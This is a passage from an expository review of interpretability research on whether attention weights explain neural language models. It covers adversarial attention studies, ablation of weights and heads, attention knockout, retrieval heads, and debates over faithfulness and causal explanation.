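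The same numbers can also be read as supporting Jain and Wallace. With these settings, the adversarial BiLSTM itself scored 0.905 on film reviews while attending to words that are a poor guide to the verdict, probably because its hidden states at those positions contain information from other words. For example, the hidden state at "and" could contain information from "brilliant". The heatmap would then highlight "and", although "brilliant" was the word that mattered. So a BiLSTM can be accurate and compute its weights in the normal way, yet have a heatmap that misleads about which words it used. The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, since ordinary training does not normally reward attention to the wrong words.

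### What both papers accept

The papers agree on much of the evidence, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that a BiLSTM's attention correlates only weakly with gradients and deletions. They also confirm that very different attention can accompany nearly the same predictions, and say this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Jain and Wallace describe attention's value as an explanation as "at best, questionable – especially when a complex encoder is used". They report much better results for the averaging model, and never claimed that attention is useless in every model.

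The two papers differ on what counterfactual weights prove. Jain and Wallace argue that if a different heatmap gives the same prediction, one cannot say that the model made the prediction *because* it attended as it did. Wiegreffe and Pinter count the alternative only if some trained model produces it, and even then they hold that the original may be one valid explanation among several. Jain and Wallace warn against using heatmaps to show which words were responsible for a prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter want researchers to run the four tests on their own model and task before deciding whether to use them this way.

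Three of Jain and Wallace's conclusions still hold after the reply. Nobody in the exchange challenged the weak correlations. The claim that predictions don't determine attention weights now has better support, because it has been demonstrated with trained models. The warning about heatmaps over mixed hidden states also holds, and the adversarial film-review model is perhaps its clearest illustration. The general claim in their title does not hold, because attention made little difference on some of the datasets, the text-by-text search exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, and the weights of ordinary models were good indicators of which words are informative.

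Neither paper established that words with large weights cause a BiLSTM's predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter make the same point about earlier work, and their own tests measure usefulness and variability rather than causation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) similarly treats attention visualisations in general as a source of plausible hypotheses about a model that do not uncover its mechanism.

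### Later work by the same researchers

In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, a short article for non-specialists, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020) stressed how much the answer depends on the task and dataset, and cautioned against a "one-size-fits-all stance". They wrote that different weights can give the same prediction, but that this is not necessarily as common as others had claimed.

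All four researchers then collaborated on a method that avoids the dispute. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, state that when vectors mix information from several words, a heatmap over the original words is misleading as an explanation. They still use attention, but only to select words. First they train a BERT classifier on full texts and score each word by the attention it receives in the second-to-last layer from the token that BERT uses for classification. Then they keep the top 10% to 30% of the words and train a second classifier on those alone. The second classifier's predictions must therefore be based on those words, whether or not the attention weights faithfully explained the first classifier.

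The second classifier often did well on the shortened texts. With 20% of the words selected by attention, it scored 0.81 on SST, against 0.90 for a model with the full sentences and at most 0.70 when gradients selected the words. With 30% of the words in a set of film reviews, it scored 0.94, against 0.95 for the full text. Gradients did better than attention on a set of reading-comprehension questions, at 0.67 against 0.63. The result is similar to that of the test with the small network, though the weights now come from a transformer. In both tests, attention is a decent way to find informative words. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot show why the first model selected those words or how the second one uses them.

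### Classifiers that read one text, and tasks that involve two

Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering, sentence-pair tasks and translation to future work. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) altered the attention weights of recurrent models on all three and found that the effect depended heavily on the task. Shuffling a trained model's attention weights lowered accuracy on film reviews from 90.7% to 85.6%. It lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 34.7% on SNLI, a sentence-pair task, and from 96.1% to 28.3% on the simplest bAbI question-answering task. On a small English–German translation dataset, the BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 1.6.

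Vashishth et al. argue that attention in a classifier of single texts only acts as a gate, which scales each hidden state according to the text itself and gives no insight into the model's reasoning. They consider attention interpretable in tasks with two texts, where it has to relate one to the other. They showed annotators 200 cases from a single-text task (film reviews) and 200 from a two-text task (bAbI questions), half of them with shuffled weights, and asked whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant. The annotators found the original weights meaningful in both tasks. Shuffling the weights reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 84% on the film reviews and from 98% to 24% on the bAbI questions.

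The drop on SNLI is large partly because of the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted sum of the words in the first sentence, and the second sentence can affect the answer only through the weights. Fixing the weights therefore hides the second sentence completely. Accuracy with uniform weights was 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. This proves that the model needs attention, but not that each heavily weighted word is responsible for the answer. Jain and Wallace's search also found very different weights that gave almost the same output for examples from SNLI, bAbI and the CNN questions. Random shuffling would rarely find such weights.

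Vashishth and colleagues also provide good evidence that attention and the rest of a model adapt to each other, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had argued. Performance fell by 6.3 percentage points when they imposed uniform weights on a trained film-review model, but by only 0.8 when they trained a model with uniform weights. In translation, the BLEU score was 1.9 when they imposed uniform weights after training and 20.9 when they trained with them. A large drop after an intervention can occur because the model wasn't trained with the new weights, so retraining gives a better idea of whether the task requires attention.

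Results differ for individual words of a translation. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) fed counterfactual weights to a decoder and found that in many cases it still produced the same word. The paper concludes that attention is not a reliable justification for the model's choices. The unchanged words are compatible with the collapse in BLEU scores. A decoder also receives the words it has already produced and can often predict the next one from them, but a translation with many other words wrong will still score badly.

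Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the adversarial training on seven classification datasets and again obtained models with similar predictions and different attention. On AG News, where uniform attention had already worked well, the divergence reached 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009. The method failed to produce different attention on question answering and SNLI. This suggests that the weights can vary less where the task depends on them, although a failure to train an adversary doesn't prove that none exists.

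Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang also asked whether the hidden states with the largest weights contain the most information about the output. Across the test texts, they grouped hidden states by the rank of their attention weight and estimated each group's mutual information with the prediction, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a BiLSTM with Bahdanau-style attention, the ranks by weight and by information had an average weighted correlation of 0.92. With dot-product attention, the average over all types of encoder was only 0.45. The adversarial models' correlations were only 0.02 to 0.09 lower than those of the ordinary models, so the states to which their attention had moved were informative too. This is consistent with the idea that a BiLSTM can carry information from one word's position to another's. They note that their analysis connects attention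 only to hidden states, and that explaining a prediction in terms of words would take a further step.

### Fixed weights in transformers

Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights of BERT and a translation transformer, one layer after another. Unlike in the recurrent models, this substantially reduced performance even on single-text classification. Shuffling is a more drastic intervention in a transformer because attention is its only way to mix information between words, whereas a BiLSTM has already done so before attention begins. In the translation model, performance fell most when they shuffled the weights that link the decoder to the source text.

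In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts, using the same average for every input. This is close to a transformer version of the uniform-weights test, except that each head keeps its typical pattern. They tested six pretrained models of the BERT family, leaving the other parameters unchanged and training a small classifier on top for each of six tasks. Replacing the weights in every head reduced performance by 8% on average. Replacing them only in the half of the heads that depended least on the input made little difference.

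The averages work because many heads do much the same thing with every text. About 90% of them mostly attended to the current token or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on BERT's special tokens. Shuffling destroys these patterns, which probably explains why it does so much more harm than averaging. In RoBERTa-base, average weights lowered accuracy on sentiment only from 0.91 to 0.87, while making each token attend only to itself lowered it to 0.80. Accuracy therefore depended on information from other words, but using the same mixture for every text was largely enough. On the harder task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, average weights lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.31.

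Hassid and colleagues connect this to the dispute about explanation, suggesting that explanations from attention matrices might not be crucial to a model's success. But the better a model performed originally, the more it lost when they replaced its attention weights with constant ones. Stronger models may therefore depend more on weights computed for the particular text than results from BERT suggest.

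For newer architectures, the answer again depends on the task. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small models based on Meta's Llama design with random mixing coefficients that never changed. These models classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 90.6% for ordinary transformers. When the task was to look up the value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence, they were right 11% of the time, while the ordinary models were always right. They were also much worse at predicting text from Wikipedia, with a perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between) of about 42, compared with 16. A heatmap for the Yelp model would be the same for every review, and the model's accuracy would not reveal this. Sentiment analysis supplied much of the early evidence on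 both sides, but it seems to be a poor task for finding out what attention does in a language model.

Larger language models can perform well with fixed or simplified attention in some heads or layers, but not in all of them. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) reports that simplifying how attention scores are computed throughout a model with 500 million parameters raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 38.1 to 79.9. A hybrid that kept some standard attention performed about as well as the original on prediction tasks. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) paused training halfway, replaced the attention weights of a quarter of the heads with averages, and then resumed. Final perplexity was 0.77% higher in a model with 124 million parameters and 0.51% higher in one with a billion. Choosing the heads at random nearly doubled that increase in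 the smaller model. These language-model experiments test whether a model needs input-dependent weights. They leave open how freely those weights could vary, because none of them trained an adversary to attend differently while making the same predictions.

The heads whose weights varied least between texts also had unusually diffuse attention. In the smaller model, their average normalised entropy was 0.84, compared with 0.68 for other heads in the same layers, and they gave less than half as much of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens. By the usual measures of spread, these would count as the heads that use the most context. They mix in information from distant tokens because their value vectors still depend on the text. Removing such heads did more harm than fixing their weights when both models trained on the same amount of text. But their weights are nearly the same for every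 text, so a heatmap of them cannot explain why the model treated one text differently from another.

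## Removing weights and heads

Shuffling or replacing attention weights tests a whole set of weights at once. People who read heatmaps usually conclude that the positions with the largest weights mattered most. Researchers test this narrower claim by removing particular weights, connections or entire heads from a trained model and checking how the output changes.

### Zeroing weights in text classifiers

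Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention than Jain and Wallace had. They asked only whether the weights identify the important hidden states, not the important words. Their models sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic, into five or ten classes. After a model computed its attention weights, they set some to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first leaves 0.75 and 0.25. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, giving the final layer inputs unlike those it was trained on.

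They began by removing only the largest weight. In the vast majority of cases, this changed the class probabilities more than removing a random weight did. But in recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, it changed the predicted class for only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. This is surprisingly low, because these models typically attend to ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is that several sentences in a document may each be enough to classify it, as in a question about sport that mentions the subject repeatedly.

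Serrano and Smith therefore removed hidden states one at a time, from the largest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. They compared this order with others, since a better ranking should change the prediction after fewer removals. Ranking by attention often beat a random order, but ranking by gradient usually did better. The gradient measures how strongly the predicted class's probability responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying each gradient by its attention weight often improved the ranking slightly further.

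Attention can rank the wrong word first, as in the earlier example of a negative review, where the words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 receive scores of 1 and −2 from the final layer. Removing the word with the larger weight leaves the prediction negative, while removing the other makes it positive. Unlike the attention weight, the gradient depends on which class each hidden state supports.

The share of hidden states that Serrano and Smith had to remove before the decision changed also depended heavily on the encoder. With a recurrent encoder, it was often very large. It was much smaller with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with two neighbours on either side, and smaller still with no encoder. With no encoder, attention also generally ranked the hidden states as well as gradients did, or better. This suggests that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a decision over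 many positions, so no small group of weights can account for the decision. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### Similar hidden states

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike the hidden states of a recurrent classifier are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

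$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. If they also have the same length, every set of attention weights gives the same weighted sum. Ordinary LSTM classifiers had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs with an added penalty for conicity. Accuracy stayed within about 8% of the original, while conicity fell by at least 70%. In the models trained with the penalty, removing hidden states in order of attention changed decisions much sooner on several datasets, and shuffling the weights changed the output significantly. In ordinary LSTMs trained on Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. The penalty reduced punctuation's share of the attention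 to 3.1%. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on every dataset except SNLI.

This is good evidence that similar hidden states are one cause of uninformative weights, because reducing the similarity made the weights more informative. It is probably not the only cause, since conicity was higher for diabetes records (0.61) than for Yelp reviews (0.53), yet Jain and Wallace had found that positive diabetes predictions depended heavily on the weights. Low conicity also doesn't guarantee that a hidden state represents its own word, because hidden states can differ from each other and still contain information from elsewhere in the text. The clearer heatmaps explain the new models, not the ordinary LSTMs people were already using.

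### One text or two

In question answering, however, even the ordinary LSTM changed its answer after few removals, because its attention tended to fall on the answer itself, which was usually a word in the passage. Vashishth and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed only the largest weight. The output changed little in tasks with a single text, even when that weight was much larger than the others, but it changed substantially in translation and in tasks with two texts.

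They attribute the difference to attention acting only as a gate in single-text classifiers. For the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", the largest weights were on "great", "too" and "bad". The gate had let through both positive and negative words, and the final layer determined which sentiment the model predicted.

This explains why a heatmap can look sensible without showing what determined the classification. But Vashishth and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a gate's weights cannot reflect the reasons for a prediction. If the gate gives a hidden state zero weight, that state cannot affect the weighted sum, whether or not the weights depend on a second text.

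### Removing whole heads

In a transformer, information can take many routes through different heads and layers, so researchers often remove entire heads. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of chosen heads by zero in trained models, without retraining them. In an English–French translation model whose encoder had six layers of 16 heads, only 8 of the 96 encoder heads changed the BLEU score significantly when removed individually, and removing half of those raised it. For most layers, a single head was enough. The clearest exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the source text, where keeping only the best head lowered the score by 13.56 points.

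The other 88 encoder heads may still matter, because if two heads do the same job, performance may drop only when both are removed. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the network, performance changed little until they had removed about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT, and then it dropped sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by continuing to train the encoder with a penalty on the number of active heads. An English–Russian model lost only 0.15 BLEU points when it kept 10 of its 48 encoder heads. Some of the remaining heads that had attended to adjacent words also began to follow grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows how few heads a model can learn to work with, which may be fewer than the original model used.

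Voita and colleagues also measured how concentrated each head's attention was by averaging its largest weight over many tokens. They then estimated each head's importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network and divides credit for it among the network's parts. Heads with concentrated attention were generally the most important. But the most important head in the first layer had a low average maximum weight, so ranking heads by concentration would have missed it. This head attended to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, its largest weight fell on the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

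Heads with no useful role still have to attend to something. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which heads that do not focus on the relevant token attend to irrelevant ones. Keeping about one head per feature the model needed was enough to preserve its performance.

### Blocking attention between chosen positions

Removing a head blocks all the information it carries. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used a more selective method, called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They stopped one position from attending to another in a given layer by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity in every head, as a causal mask does for later positions.

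They applied it to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, a GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers for those words came earlier. A connection can thus be essential in some layers and unimportant in others, which an average over layers would hide.

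The word "Apple" does not appear in the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that the vector at the subject's last token gradually acquired information about many things associated with the subject. Most of this information came from the early feedforward layers, and disabling ten consecutive early feedforward layers reduced the share of related words among the vector's top associations by about 88%. Attention in the upper layers then extracted the answer. A large weight on "Music" could therefore mark a position the model needed, even though the fact came from training rather than the text. People who use attention to check whether an answer came from a document need to allow for this.

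The exact mechanism varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Alibaba's Qwen models, the early attention layers contribute more than the feedforward layers to recalling facts at the end of the subject. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that knockout can miss information that has already passed between two positions in earlier layers, so they blocked several consecutive layers at a time. They also cut connections regardless of their weights, so their results show which connections mattered but not whether larger weights had larger effects.

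### Retrieval heads

Some heads do seem to be responsible for finding information in a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only that sentence answers. They counted a head as copying a token if its largest attention weight fell on that token in the hidden sentence while the model was generating the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, its retrieval score is

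$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the share of a sentence's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in models from four families.

The score shows only that a head attends to the right token at the right time. It would be the same whether the largest weight was 0.95 or 0.05, and it does not establish that the head supplies the token. Evidence for that comes from masking heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, performance on the test fell below 50 in every model. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, but the model without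 its retrieval heads fluently recommended going to the beach.

Masking retrieval heads also affected more realistic tasks, substantially lowering a Mistral model's scores on questions about recent news articles. It hurt performance when the model reasoned step by step, which requires referring back to the question and earlier steps, but made little difference when the model answered directly, presumably from memory. The masked heads therefore matter most when the model has to rely on its context, so they are linked to context reliance much more closely than a measure of spread is.

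Wu and colleagues noticed that only the strongest retrieval heads were active in every test, and later work further complicates the idea of a fixed set. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) finds that the active heads change as the model generates text, and that other heads cannot replace those in use at a given step. Which heads are identified also depends on the test. *DySCO* (2026) selects heads by how much attention passes between a question and the relevant context, which does not require them to copy words exactly. The proportion of retrieval heads is not always 5% either. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) finds that, among models of the same size, those with fewer, wider heads have about as many retrieval heads as the others, so retrieval heads make up a larger proportion of the total.

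### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head's effect on the output depends on its value and output matrices, and it can be the opposite of what a heatmap suggests. In the well-studied task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", certain heads in GPT-2 attend to "Mary" and make the model more likely to predict that name. But *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a "negative mover head" in a medium-sized GPT-2 that lowers the score of whatever name it attends to, even though a large weight from that head looks like support for the name on a heatmap.

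Attention weights also leave open why a head looks where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, an Anthropic study of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model, address this by breaking down the scores that determine the weights. They use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few active features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. If the receiving position has features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the source position has features $g_n$ with strengths $b_n$, the score between them is, apart from scaling, bias and error terms,

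$$s \;\propto\; \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\,(f_m W^Q)\cdot(g_n W^K)$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In one test, the model was given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and predicted "Sally". The heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues checked this by changing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where it affected the attention scores of those heads. The model then predicted other typical names for aunts.

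In another example, averaging over heads can discard the explanation entirely. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A heatmap averaged over both groups could look much the same for either answer.

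Anthropic researchers have since examined what heads do across ordinary text, not just in selected tasks. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head that links rhyming lines. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" and helps predict another line break. The rhyme determines where the head attends, but the head copies the line break. Another head connects the two halves of a year such as 1776, joins the pieces of long words, and helps track line length. These functions appear unrelated, so a large weight from this head means something different in each case.

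Luger and colleagues also found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an "a" with a weight of 0.87. The passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head tends to connect places that don't belong together, but this can't be inferred from the words "Ivory" and "a" alone.

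These accounts explain much more than a heatmap, but they are still incomplete. Kamath and colleagues explain scores one pair of positions at a time, but a weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. The features also don't capture all of each vector. Luger and colleagues could not fully characterise two of the four heads they describe in detail. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) break down the scores differently, by looking for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains models further so that fewer connections are left to explain.

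### When removal gives the wrong answer

Most of these experiments infer a component's importance from what happens without it. That inference can fail in either direction.

Removing a head can make it seem more important than it is. Later layers learn to work with the vectors that earlier layers normally produce, and a head's output may never be zero in normal operation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing even an irrelevant head can therefore disrupt relevant later components by pushing them into unfamiliar states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention often produce internal states outside a model's natural range. Some of these states are harmless, but others can activate behaviour that plays no part in the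 model's normal operation.

The effect of a removal on the output can also understate a component's importance, because other components compensate. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied the Mary-and-John task in the smallest GPT-2 and disabled the three main heads that copy the correct name. The model's preference for that name over the wrong one fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads contributed more. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise have explained the compensation.

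Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair across several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the model overcompensated, so no standard correction would recover a head's true contribution from the effect of removing it. Part of the compensation came from the final normalisation step, which rescales the whole vector when a component is missing.

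Some apparent repair may occur because later heads have less signal to cancel. In the Mary-and-John task, some later heads normally make the correct name less likely, and this effect weakened once the main heads were removed. If a later head always cancels part of an earlier head's signal, removing that signal also removes the cancellation, so no repair mechanism is needed to explain the change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) investigates such responses by intervening on two of the main heads at different strengths, from weakening their signal to cancelling and then reversing it. It compares ten later heads that the intervention can affect with ten earlier heads that it cannot.

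Researchers have several ways to reduce these problems. To avoid unfamiliar states, they can replace a head's output with its average over many texts instead of zero. This changes the question slightly. If a head adds the same useful vector to every text, zeroing it does harm but averaging does not, so averaging tests only whether the model needs the part that varies with the input. Another option, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes in its review of such methods, is causal scrubbing, which substitutes outputs the model computed for other inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant output $a^*$ that does the least damage:

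$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss when the component always outputs } a\big]$$

If zeroing or averaging a component does more damage than replacing it with a well-chosen constant, the extra damage comes from a poor choice of replacement and does not show that the model needed the information the component carried. But later components can still compensate for a well-chosen constant.

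To deal with compensation, researchers can remove groups of heads together and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size, as Wu and colleagues did. They can also freeze the attention weights of the heads they are not changing. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to stop the model from predicting "Sally", and suspected that other heads were taking over. When they froze the other heads' weights, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. Freezing creates a combination of weights that the model would not have computed by itself, so it can again put the model in an unfamiliar state. But it comes closer to measuring how much the model was using the removed heads, while ordinary removal measures how well the model can perform without them.

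## What counts as an explanation

Suppose a BiLSTM reads a film review that begins "brilliant and moving performances" and rates it as positive. It puts 90% of its attention on the hidden state at "and", which contains information from "brilliant". A developer who wants to know which input words mattered will get the wrong answer from the heatmap. The heatmap does show a researcher where the final layer got its information if the hidden-state vectors have similar lengths, because most of the weighted sum then comes from the position of "and". A reader who wants to check the rating quickly will find a highlight on "and" useless and would prefer one on "brilliant and moving", even if the model had never used those words.

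Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that whether attention is explanation depends on how explanation is defined. Much of the later argument is about which definition to use.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg find no agreed way to compare an explanation with a model's reasoning. Existing tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions. The "model assumption" is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models count against attention as an explanation, because these models reproduce another model's predictions with different attention heatmaps. The "prediction assumption" is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace rely on this assumption when they search for different attention weights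 on the same text. Deletion tests such as Serrano and Smith's rely on the "linearity assumption", which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without endorsing them, and each can fail. The small transformers that learned to balance brackets had very different attention patterns but were about equally accurate. If they used different methods, their heatmaps should differ. The linearity assumption fails whenever either of two words alone would be enough for a prediction. When an explanation fails a test based on one of these assumptions, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the assumption may be wrong for that model.

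Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples to explanation methods. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and must be wrong on some inputs. Every method therefore has counterexamples. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for particular inputs, and whether that is enough for it to be useful.

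Judging faithfulness by degree suits the evidence on attention well, since Jain and Wallace's results varied with the encoder and, in the diabetes model, even with the predicted class. But Jacovi and Goldberg leave open how to measure those degrees, and without a measure, researchers could call almost any heatmap "faithful enough". Jacovi and Goldberg also reject the common practice of calling attention inherently interpretable because it is part of the model, and think this claim needs testing like any other.

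### Finding the words that mattered

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) points out that papers in the dispute seldom state an explanation's purpose or intended user. Usually the implied goal is to find the input tokens most relevant to a prediction, and the implied user is a model developer. Developers need faithful explanations, even ones that sound absurd. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of an AI system that bases its predictions on the belief that the god of thunder is angry. Few people would accept that as an explanation, but the system's designer would need to know about it.

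Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention for this goal and user, because input saliency methods already score each input token by its effect on the output. Most of these methods account for the whole computation from the word vectors to the prediction, whereas an attention weight describes only one step of it. They find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients instead of using the gradients themselves. Computing a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass through the network, so convenience is also a weak argument for attention.

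They distinguish a model's sensitivity to an input from the input's saliency, meaning its contribution to the output. The gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying it by the input gives a measure of saliency:

$$\nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

If $f = 10x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 5$, the model is ten times as sensitive to the first input, but the second contributes five times as much to the output.

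Both measures can miss an important input once the output has levelled off. Suppose the output equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 3$ the gradient is 0, although the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over $m$ steps from a baseline $b$ to the actual input:

$$(x_i - b_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(b+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

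With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives the correct contribution of 1. A different baseline would give a different answer.

Bastings and Filippova admit that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that one score per token can explain a complicated model only in a narrow sense. A bigger problem for their proposal is that the methods disagree, so a developer who replaces attention with saliency still has to decide which method to trust. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the top 10% of tokens that several methods selected in a sentiment analysis task. Integrated gradients and LIME had only 16% of their tokens in common, when random selection would give 10%. The largest overlap between any two methods was 49%.

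Attention sometimes did better than the saliency methods. When Pruthi and colleagues deleted the tokens each method selected, the model's output fell by an average of 0.28 for attention and 0.17 for integrated gradients. LIME did best, at 0.32, but it has an advantage because it learns from texts with words removed. Bastings and Filippova are right that attention leaves out most of the computation, but on this model it was better at finding influential words than several methods designed for that purpose.

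### Whether attention can be a cause

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) uses the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, in which a causal explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. Showing this requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes one variable while holding the other relevant ones constant. If A affects C both directly and through B, an experimenter has to hold B fixed to find A's direct effect.

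Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can intervene on attention in this way, because the weights depend on the layers below them and the model learned all its parameters together. They conclude that "attention weights alone cannot be used as causal explanations for model behavior". They also warn that explanations that only look causal can do harm, for instance when people try to reverse a decision by changing things that had no effect on it. However, they defend the counterfactual weights on one point, since a link between a word and a prediction can be real even if it makes no sense to a human reader.

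They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations. In one of their examples, from mathematics, the layout of the bridges of Königsberg explains why nobody could cross each of them exactly once, and the explanation does not involve tracing any causes. Brunner and colleagues' theorem about attention similarly explains why different weights can give the same output, and it does so without following any particular computation.

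But their argument against causal explanation goes too far. A researcher can fix every hidden state in a network and change a single attention weight, which is more control than most sciences allow. Jain and Wallace held the hidden states fixed when they shuffled the weights, so they measured a causal effect of the weights on the prediction, though not the effect of the words.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* takes nearly the opposite position to Grimsley and colleagues, arguing that isolating causes in a model requires systematically varying its components and studying the effects. Experiments that block attention between two positions, or change one feature inside a head, follow the same principle. These experiments can push a model into unfamiliar states, so they need careful design, but this does not prove that causal explanation is impossible. Grimsley and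 colleagues' conclusion is easier to defend if the emphasis is on "alone", since a heatmap without any intervention does not establish a cause.

### Attention as a partial account

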